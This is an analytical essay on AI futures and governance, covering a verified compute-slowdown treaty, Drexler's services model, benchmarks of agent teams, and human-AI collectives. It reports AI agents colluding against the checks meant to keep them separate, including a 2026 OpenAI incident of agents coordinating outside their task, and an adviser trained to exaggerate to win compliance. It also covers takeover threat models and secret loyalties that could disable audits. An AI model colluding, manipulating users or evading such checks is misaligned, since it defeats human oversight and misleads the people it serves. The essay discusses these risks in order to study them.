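The most dangerous cheat would be a government that read everyone else's research and kept its own discoveries secret. Publication removes much of the profit motive for hiding a better algorithm, since an honest company's rivals would copy it anyway, but a government might still hide one for military advantage. Inspectors who count a country's chips wouldn't detect such a discovery. Alexander concedes that no such agreement could work if algorithms improved enough to train dangerous AI on a university's computers. The co-author puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes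 the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other parties to respond, at about 20%.

### If the agreement collapses

By 2034 the world has about 200 times as much compute as in 2029, so a new race would be much faster than the one the agreement stopped. To prevent this, America and China adopt "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the agreement failed, neither could defend its sites, so each would destroy its own chips rather than let the other seize them. Both would be left with smaller stores of chips, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also relies on vulnerable data centres, but here both countries consent in advance.

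Destroying the chips would undo only part of the progress. Years of published algorithms would survive, so the new race would start well ahead of where the old one stopped.

### Plans B, C, D and a full stop

AI 2040 compares Plan A with other choices the United States could make in 2029. Eli Lifland estimated each plan's results, and the last column gives the range among five of the authors.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
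|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down under a verified agreement | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow American companies by law | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses some of its lead for safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

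All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. They dislike Plan B because it risks war and because a government might carry out the sabotage but skip the safety work. Plan C can't slow AI development by more than a few months without letting rivals catch up. The authors' estimates differ widely. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover, while Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55%. In an earlier ranking, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation, a quarter of the 28% that Lifland's figure implies. Larsen points out in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that nobody has publicly worked out any alternative plan in comparable detail, which makes problems in those plans harder to find.

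The table omits Plan S, a full stop in which governments would ban frontier training and research into better algorithms while existing models kept running. AI 2040 says this might be better than Plan A and would be harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong. It prefers Plan A because it expects any agreement to fail eventually. During a stop, alignment researchers would have no systems more advanced than the existing ones to study, so they would have learned less by the time the race resumed than under Plan A.

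One author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the rate is constant, that is about 7% a year, which would give a stop only a 3% chance of lasting 50 years. Plan A has to last from 2029 to 2040, and at the same rate it would have only a 47% chance of surviving intact. Its advantage is that a late collapse would leave several years of research on expert-level AI. Someone who thinks alignment needs 50 years rather than ten should still prefer a stop, despite the low odds of it lasting that long.

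### Would governments agree?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even if the US and China face a shared danger, they still have to settle who keeps the lead. Plan A wins China over by giving it algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

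Kokotajlo replies that America would also be protecting itself. Nuclear weapons hardly ever threaten the country that owns them, but an American superintelligence could turn on Americans or help a president become a dictator. He compares the cooperation he has in mind to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the atomic bomb project. Rivals can therefore cooperate without trusting each other, but Germany was visibly at war with both countries, whereas many politicians don't yet believe in superintelligence. One reader of the launch post objected that a government that did believe in it would more likely take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands under a treaty.

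Even willing governments would need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how to make compute visible and vulnerable but provides no decision procedures. The co-author answers that national regulators could see one another's rules and negotiate until they matched. An essay in favour of the plan, *total research transparency would be nice*, also treats this openness as the main way to decide the rules. But openness can't force anyone to compromise. If China thought a model was safe and America didn't, America's strongest threat would be to end the agreement, which is too drastic for most disputes.

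### Concentration of power and the singleton question

The agreement would itself concentrate power, because the United States and China would control the world's supply of AI chips. Alexander describes the other members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". AI 2040 responds that there would be no global regulator, that dozens of companies would compete at the frontier, and that open research would make it very hard to build secret loyalties into a model. These are good protections against a power-hungry chief executive, but they are weaker against two superpowers that agree with each other, or against a government whose citizens have no jobs and live on its dividend.

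The Consortium of the 2030s would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because either superpower could end it by leaving. But around 2040, in Alexander's account, aligned AI systems get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still decide everyday policy. The systems have the values of different countries and companies, and settle conflicts by bargaining. If they always reached agreement and nobody could overrule them, they would fit Bostrom's definition. In that case, Plan A would have delayed a singleton and given more people a say in its values, but would not have prevented one.

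### What a delay would cost

A superintelligence might cure most diseases, so some people would die during the delay who could have been saved. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years. On Lifland's figures, Plan A cuts the risk of a misaligned takeover from 75% to 28%, a reduction of about 63%. If the risk of extinction fell by the same proportion, the delay would save, on average, about 500 million of the 8 billion people now alive if the risk started at 10%, and about 1.5 billion if it started at 30%. At 10%, the low end of the group's estimate, the delay could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, but only if superintelligence would otherwise have ended all deaths from 2030.

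That assumption is extreme, and Alexander expects Plan A's expert-level AI to cure cancer by 2035 anyway. But he worries about delaying too long, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible during a delay, so he thinks it should last decades at most.

### Calls and agreements in 2026

No step towards a slowdown so far is legally binding. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to having the evaluators, but it could withdraw that promise.

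On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Plan A would replace this kind of promise. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarises the plan's central claim as the need for a treaty on compute instead of voluntary commitments by laboratories.

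In September statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States and China promise a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The statements do not commit either country to limiting training or admitting inspectors. Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

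Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made by AI, but also that America would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement.

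The AI Futures Project has changed its advice since July and now suggests that America might start with domestic rules. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. In August the group's proposals included a temporary pause on more capable models and a rule that only models at least nine months old may automate AI research. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading laboratories spend about half their compute on AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race significantly. Congress could pass such a limit without China's consent. But Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which would rule out both the limit and the Consortium.

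## Many AI services and agents with no single leader

*AI 2040* relies on a treaty to keep dozens of companies level at the frontier. Power over AI might stay divided even without a treaty if superhuman capability comes from many systems that each do part of the work. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes superintelligence as a growing set of services instead of a single mind.

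### Services that build other services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a system that performs a task with a limited scope and a definite end, such as translating a document, designing a bridge or checking someone else's design. He calls the whole set "comprehensive AI services". No single service can do everything, but together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, because some of them build new services. He expects these services to grow out of ordinary automation, as AI gradually takes over the tasks that make up AI research.

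The result is the same loop that drives an intelligence explosion, but no system in it rewrites itself. One service might propose training methods while others test them or build products from the results. Drexler compares this to today's research community, where loosely connected groups together improve the technology.

He also separates developing a service from using it. A translation service doesn't need to know how to design AI. Developers of self-driving cars can pool experience from millions of miles of driving a day, then release a tested version that stays the same until the next upgrade.

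Translation also shows why a very capable service needn't have ambitions. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when the text is translated. Gathering resources for the future would waste computing power that its developers want to save. Drexler adds that, by Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, even a very intelligent system can serve a small goal. The services as a whole would still tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, as businesses in an economy do. Drexler compares this to a tropism, such as a plant's growth towards light, which requires no plan.

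His model describes how AI systems fit together, not who owns them. One company could own every important service, and its directors could use them to take power. The model leads to a multipolar outcome only if ownership also stays divided, for example because firms trade and copy innovations as Hanson expected.

### Companies, markets and directed collectives

Genewein and colleagues build on Drexler's idea but start with more capable parts, namely AGI agents, which could combine in several ways.

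A fully automated company could become a group agent, with goals and beliefs that differ from those of its members. Ordinary voting can produce this difference. Suppose three AI directors agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and the last thinks it is profitable but unsafe. If they vote on each question separately, majorities of two to one find the product safe and profitable. The company then launches a product that two of its three directors would have rejected. Aligning each member therefore doesn't determine what the group will do.

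In a market of AI agents, nobody plans the overall result. Agents buy and sell services, and prices or auctions direct work to the agents that can do it best. Genewein and colleagues think such an economy could produce discoveries and allocate resources at unprecedented speed, in ways that no participant would fully understand.

A central planner could also direct the agents, which might all be copies of one model. Human organisations need layers of management because a person can talk to only a limited number of others. If each manager can supervise ten people, a company with 10,000 workers needs four layers. An AI chief executive could talk to all 10,000 directly. Because such a collective has a single leader, it could become a singleton. Genewein and colleagues expect different forms of organisation to suit different situations, and ask how the design of rules and markets could influence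 which forms arise.

A collective might also improve itself. When its members specialise, they can do the same work with fewer resources and use what they save to add agents and specialise further. Human societies became more capable partly this way. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. Today's AI collectives gain mostly from working in parallel rather than from specialising, because their "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions.

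### Dividing a research task

Suppose a manufacturer wants a battery fluid that works at −30°C. Drexler's outline for engineering design suggests how services could divide the work. One service discusses the request with the manufacturer, and another turns it into a precise specification of temperature, cost and toxicity. Search agents propose fluids, and a scoring service simulates each one and compares it with the specification. A shared library stores the results for later projects, and people decide which fluids to make and test.

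Suppose each search agent has a 20% chance of finding a fluid that works. If ten agents explore different families of chemicals and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the scoring service picks out a working fluid 90% of the time when there is one, the collective delivers one in about 80% of cases, four times the rate of a single search agent. But if all ten are copies that pursue the same idea, they succeed or fail together, and the collective delivers a working fluid in only 18% of cases.

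Dividing the work also saves time, up to a point. Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, with 80 hours of searching and 20 hours of writing the specification and comparing results, and only the searching can be divided. If each agent also adds 0.3 hours of coordination, 20 agents need 4 hours for searching and 6 for coordination, so they finish in 30 hours. Eighty agents need only 1 hour for searching but 24 for coordination, so they take 45 hours.

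A single agent could also make ten different attempts, one after another. So to test whether teamwork itself helps, researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same amount of computing power.

### What tests of agent teams have found

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared single agents with four kinds of team:

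- Independent: the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers together.
- Centralised: a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents debate as equals.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, which can also talk to one another.

The study covered 260 combinations of model, type of task and organisation. The table compares each task's best and worst kind of team with a single agent.

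| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
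| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, so the benefit depended almost entirely on how well the team suited the task. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third examines operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. Making an object in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A centralised team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although one lookup provided the recipe and every agent could already see the inventory.

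Communication also uses up a fixed budget quickly. A single agent took 7.2 rounds of reasoning per task on average, while a centralised team took 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of rounds, T, for a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Ten agents would need about 157 rounds. The study's average budget of 4,800 tokens gives a single agent about 670 tokens per round, but it would give a team of ten only about 30, roughly one sentence. In tests of two Google models in teams of up to nine agents, the weaker model performed best with seven. The stronger model performed best with fewer when its agents debated as equals.

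Teams made fewer mistakes when agents checked one another's work. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents and 54% for centralised teams. The study's figure of 17-fold error amplification for independent agents measures extra work caused by poor coordination, not how often they failed.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule matched 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks. It is only a rough guide, because debating teams gained a little on office tasks where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Under a stricter statistical test that accounts for the study having only six types of task, the underlying effect is a tendency rather than a confirmed result. If the rule is right, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, and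 collectives will matter mainly for problems that no single agent can yet solve.

Other studies are no more encouraging. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times as much computing power scored 0.739, the same as a single agent. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when told who the expert was. The agents compromised instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did this more. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Voting and debate often improve answers, and a team can handle material too long for one agent, but its members may work from conflicting information or have to wait for the slowest member.

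These results count against the idea that adding agents automatically adds intelligence. They are weaker evidence about a future collective with millions of members, because Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and their agents communicated in text. The researchers suggest that models able to share their internal states directly might coordinate with much less overhead.

### Why divided AI might be safer

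Even a collective that gained little from teamwork might be easier to control. Developers can limit what a service knows, how much computing power it uses and how long it remembers, without understanding its inner workings. They can also watch which other services it uses. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production has good reason to consult services on preparing and delivering food, but a request for help making nerve poisons should trigger a warning.

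Separate systems can also check one another. Engineers already ask for competing proposals, independent reviews and deliberate attempts to break a design, and AI services could do the same at a superhuman level. The compromising that Pappu and colleagues observed weakens an expert's advice, but it also reduces a saboteur's influence.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, adds political reasons. A single organisation in charge of AI would be a prime target for theft and extortion, and rivals might attack before it became too strong. It would probably also test its systems less thoroughly than many developers and users would, so an AI could deceive it more easily. But the essay concedes that more groups would gain access to cyberweapons and engineered diseases, and that any of them might attempt a takeover. Spreading AI across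 many groups also makes it harder to switch off, as in Takahashi's ecosystem outcome.

### Decentralised defence and tool AI

The Foresight Institute has developed two scenarios for a future without a single leader. One relies on decentralised defensive technology and the other on tool AI, meaning very capable systems that do specialised work under human direction.

Defence matters because small risks add up when many groups have dangerous technology. Suppose 100 groups each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 9.5% a year. A world government could reduce that risk by watching everyone. Defences that stopped nine in ten attacks would reduce it to about 1% without putting anyone in charge.

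The institute's essay uses seL4, the small core of an operating system, to show what such a defence might look like. Each program gets access only to what it needs for its task, so an attacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the rest. Researchers have proved mathematically that the core keeps programs apart, and it protected autonomous vehicles in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The essay also proposes paying for AI systems that find security flaws, and using encryption to let organisations train a shared model without revealing their data, though this encryption isn't yet practical for large AI systems. Defence is much harder in biology, where nobody can redesign the human body to remove its weaknesses, so a few kinds of attack might account for most of the remaining risk.

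In the tool scenario, scientists use many specialised systems instead of handing research to one general agent. The essay mentions BrainGPT, which predicts the results of neuroscience experiments about as well as human researchers, and a program from the research organisation FutureHouse that answers questions about biology papers. If such tools are open and work together, a laboratory can combine them for a project and replace any that perform badly. In the battery example, people would give each tool its task and choose the next step themselves.

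That arrangement may not last, since Stanford's Virtual Lab already has an AI agent that coordinates other agents and specialised programs such as AlphaFold. According to the essay, it may not matter whether such tools become agents, provided they are part of a system of checks and balances from the start. The safety of this future would then depend more on those checks than on the tools being narrow.

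### Whether general agents would replace the tools

A company that can choose between a set of tools and one agent that runs the whole project may prefer the agent. The tests by Kim and colleagues suggest that the agent would sometimes also get better results. In those tests, a single agent kept the whole problem in view and beat every kind of team at planning and fixing software. Some owners will also want an agent that makes as much money as possible with little supervision. Drexler counts such agents among the hardest problems for his model.

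He answers that a general agent would need all the same abilities as the services, only hidden inside one system. Combining the services would add risk without adding ability. People would also lose little by keeping important decisions for themselves, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Where speed matters, people can approve a response in advance, as in American nuclear strategy.

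This explains why customers don't need a general agent, but they may still buy one for convenience. Drexler thinks that services would make general agents easier to build, and that someone will probably build them unless others prevent it. He hopes that superhuman services will be providing security by then. The order of events has so far favoured his critics, since companies already sell general agents but nobody has a comprehensive set of superhuman services to contain them. Customers could still adopt a weaker version of his proposal by hiring general agents for one project at a time, with a fixed budget and no memory of earlier work.

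### Collusion

Mutual checks fail if the systems cooperate against their users. According to Drexler, this is easier when the systems are few and similar, deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can carry out a plot even if some of them refuse to join. Developers can reverse each condition by using many different critics, giving them opposing goals, erasing their memory between tasks, and letting any one of them expose a problem.

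Suppose ten critics examine a dishonest proposal, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 50%, the same as with a single critic.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had assigned to work separately coordinated outside their task. This is strong evidence against relying on instructions alone to keep agents apart, but weaker evidence against the arrangement Drexler recommends, in which the systems have different histories and opposing goals, and know only what their tasks require.

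A more speculative worry is that superintelligent systems could collude without communicating, because each could work out that others like it would reach the same conclusion. Drexler replies that they would also work out that some of their critics were unlike them and had opposing goals, so deception would be too risky.

Diversity will probably be the hardest condition to meet. A few companies make the leading models and train them on much of the same text, so critics from different suppliers may still miss the same errors. One persuasive agent might also sway many others, and Genewein and colleagues list defences against such cascades among the open research questions.

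### Harm from competition

Competition can push people out of important decisions, as in the gradual loss of control, but it can also harm them while they still choose freely. Suppose developers train an AI adviser to maximise total benefits. Its plan is worth $100 to each client who follows it, and 40% do, so it scores $40 per client. It could double its score by exaggerating until 80% of clients followed the plan.

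Drexler would instead score the plan only by how well it works for those who follow it. The honest adviser and the exaggerating one would then both score $100, so training would no longer reward manipulation. But he admits that competition may undo this. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive ones, just as the most widely read news is often false, and adding suppliers that also compete for attention doesn't help.

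The institute's essay proposes AI representatives that make it easier for people to cooperate. A representative could search for partners, negotiate terms and help enforce the agreement. Programs that can read one another's code could also check in advance whether a promise will be kept. Companies that would all prefer stricter standards but fear being undercut could then commit to them together.

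Better bargaining would help with problems that the parties want to solve, though they would still need proof that the code they had read was the code actually running. Better bargaining could also hurt people outside the agreement, for example if companies used it to fix prices. Governments would still have to protect those people, probably with AI of their own.

### From many powers to one

A balance among many powers might only postpone a singleton. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that one of them gains permanent control. The chance of this happening within 50 years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and over several centuries it becomes almost certain. The most likely winner might be a directed collective that coordinates better than a market and buys or defeats its competitors.

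The coordination overhead that Kim and colleagues measured would make this harder if it also applied to much larger collectives, because a growing collective would use more and more of its effort on communication. More efficient communication between models would reduce this problem.

The yearly risk also needn't stay constant. If it started at 2% and fell by a tenth each year, the total risk would never exceed about 18%, however long the balance lasted. A multipolar world could therefore be stable in the long run, but only if defences kept improving faster than the means of attack.

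The powers might also form a singleton by agreement, for instance by creating a common authority to control weapons that none of them could defend against alone. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a democratic world republic, so a multipolar world could end without a takeover.

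## People and AI systems as one collective intelligence

Drexler's services are all AI, and people mostly set their tasks and approve the results. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in *Science* in March, the Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) instead make people part of the superhuman system. They expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, in a society that becomes more capable the way a city grows. They call the picture of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

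They use "intelligence explosion" more broadly than Good did, to include any leap in what a population can work out, even one that took thousands of years. They can therefore claim that the next explosion has already begun, even if AI never compresses years of progress into months.

### Earlier leaps in intelligence

According to Evans and colleagues, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last one had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved knowledge into institutions that outlived their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, so in this sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

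In their view, AI continues the series because language models learn from what people have said and written to one another. People and AI would work together in mixed teams, or "centaurs". One person might direct many agents, one agent might serve many people, and anyone might move between several teams in a day. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the work and combine the results.

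The primate example is weaker than it looks because, under the social brain hypothesis, which Evans and colleagues cite, primates that live in larger groups also have relatively larger brains. Individual brains therefore improved along with social life. The later leaps were social because earlier societies couldn't redesign their members' brains or copy their best thinkers. They could only organise people better, whereas AI developers can do all three. Even if the next leap is social, it needn't include people. A collective of AI agents alone, one of the four routes Genewein and colleagues describe, would fit the pattern equally well.

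### The global brain and closer merging

The idea that people and their machines could form one intelligence is much older than language models. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has developed it since the 1990s. His *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces it back to writers such as the Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer, who compared society to an organism, and H. G. Wells, who wanted a "world brain" of knowledge that everyone could use. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, Heylighen defines the global brain as the intelligent network that all people form with their computers and the links between them. No person, organisation or computer controls it.

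Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed making the web learn as a brain does. The link between two pages would grow stronger whenever a reader opened both in quick succession, and links that nobody used would eventually disappear. After thousands of readers had browsed the pages, the links would reflect what they had collectively found useful, without anyone having planned it.

Across the whole web, however, the owners of different servers would have to agree on how to change their links. Heylighen considered using a central database of everyone's browsing instead, but thought it fitted poorly with a network that nobody controls. Search engines and online shops now keep databases of this kind, and their owners decide how to use them. So a network can look leaderless to its users while a few companies control the most important parts.

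In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) predicted that superhuman intelligence would be spread across a network of people and artefacts, not concentrated in one AI. Some proposals would join people and artefacts more closely. For example, a neural interface, which connects a brain directly to a computer, might let someone consult the network just by thinking.

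The biologist Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, asks whether people and AI could become a single unit of evolution. For that to happen, children would have to inherit the interactions with AI that affect their survival and reproduction. They already inherit their parents' genes, and parents could copy the programs on their own AI devices to their children's. Rainey thinks this could begin soon, but each round of inheritance takes a human generation, which is too slow to influence a takeoff that lasts months or years. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a person and an AI that became one evolutionary individual would still need some further organisation to become one mind.

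### Debate inside one model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also took part in an experiment that their essay relies on. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to four ordinary models and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their working before they answer. They used another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviours in the working: asking a question and answering it, changing viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them.

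The researchers compared the models' reasoning on the same problems and adjusted for its length. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base. It was also 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. QwQ-32B differed from its ordinary counterpart by 29 to 46 points, depending on the behaviour.

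Gemini also divided the reasoning into voices with different personalities and expertise. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on one chemistry problem, it found five voices, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions. To test this method, the researchers gave Gemini transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four. Gemini can therefore tell real speakers apart fairly well, but the voices it finds in a model's reasoning can't be checked this way because there are no real speakers to compare them with.

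To find out whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers intervened in a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They located a pattern of internal activity that accompanies conversational surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 gives 32. The table shows the model's accuracy on 1,024 problems.

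| Surprise pattern | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

With the pattern strengthened, the model also checked its results about six more times per problem. In a statistical analysis, checking and similar habits accounted for just over a fifth of the gain. Accuracy was only about 4 points higher when the researchers strengthened random conversational patterns than when they strengthened random patterns of other kinds. The doubling therefore came from one carefully selected pattern, and there is much weaker evidence that conversational patterns in general improve accuracy.

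In another experiment, the researchers trained the small model Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 training steps. Questions and conflicts between viewpoints became more common, although the training did not reward them directly. Reconciliation between viewpoints hardly increased, so the voices seem to have competed more than they cooperated.

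Models first trained on example dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue version of Qwen reached 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. A Qwen model first trained on neither eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

### From one model to separate minds

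Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. That claim is too strong, because the intervention involved one small model and one arithmetic game. For the large models, the evidence is a statistical association.

Voices inside one model also differ from separate minds. They share the same weights, memory and training reward. None of them owns anything or has a reason to cheat the others, and one company can switch them all off. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) distinguishes the number of personas a user meets from the number of agents that produce them. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contains many voices but comes from one agent. A society of people and AI would contain many personas and many agents. It would also need ways to deal with fraud, secrecy and conflicts of interest, which the experiment doesn't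 test.

The result could count against a plural future. If one model alone can hold a useful debate, a company has less reason to pay for several agents, let alone people. In their team tests, Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that separate agents did no better on average than a single one.

Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the models simulate a group or a single mind imagining a group. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), takes the finding as a sign that models solve hard problems by simulating a world that includes other minds. On either interpretation, the experiment shows how one system reasons, and whether billions of systems with different owners would reason well together is a separate question about institutions.

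### Institutional alignment

Developers often align a model by having people rate its answers and training it to produce the kind they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that the method can work for billions of agents. They propose institutional alignment, which relies on roles and rules instead of each agent's character. A courtroom, for example, works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, regardless of who fills them.

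Their main example is government, where a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring program for discrimination and a court's AI could check whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they warn, America's financial regulator will be hiring business graduates with spreadsheets to catch trading systems that use AI to collude.

Suppose the labour department's AI sends the hiring program 10,000 invented applications, in pairs that differ only in whether the applicant seems to be a man or a woman. The program invites 30% of the men and 21% of the women to an interview. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that American regulators have traditionally used as a rough warning sign, so an official opens an investigation. The company's AI can challenge the test, and a judge can decide whether the challenge is sound.

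For this check to work, legislators would have to give the department money and access to the program, engineers would have to build the auditor and keep it up to date, and courts would have to settle when its findings count as evidence. Evans and colleagues describe what such systems should do but not who would build them. A department that couldn't afford its own model would probably buy one from a leading developer, perhaps the one that supplied the company. Both systems might then miss the same problems, and a secret loyalty in the shared model could disable the check entirely.

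The courtroom comparison also implies that an AI could take over a person's role if it did the job better, since what matters is the role, not who holds it. Evans and colleagues insist that humans remain in the loop, but their principle doesn't guarantee this. People would stay only if they remained useful or a law reserved certain roles for them.

### Whether people would keep a useful part

Many experiments have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The table gives the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

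| | Studies from 2020 to mid-2023 | Studies of generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of +0.53 means the average human-AI combination does better than about 70% of people working alone. A difference of −0.35 means it beats only about 36% of the performances of whichever partner is better alone. So AI helps people, but adding a person to the AI often makes the result worse.

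The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is within the margins of error. The newer figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test AI alone. That figure may be somewhat too pessimistic, since picking the better of two noisy scores tends to overstate the better one.

In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI gained when people were better than AI at the task and lost when AI was better. In the 2026 analysis, they did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. To see why, suppose four-fifths of cases are routine. An AI gets 90% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones right, and a person gets 70% of both. The AI alone then scores 82%. Giving the unusual cases to the person raises the score to 86%, while letting the person overrule the AI in a random tenth of all cases lowers it to about 81%. Dividing the work stops helping once the AI is better than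 the person at unusual cases too. If it gets 75% of them right, it scores 87% alone, and giving them to the person lowers the score to 86%.

Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models were probably out of date. More capable models could make the shortfall larger, since human-AI combinations do worst when the AI is stronger than the person. But a good design might help people keep up. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes a 2026 study of 94 university students in which those who used an AI that questioned them scored higher on their research projects and on reflective thinking.

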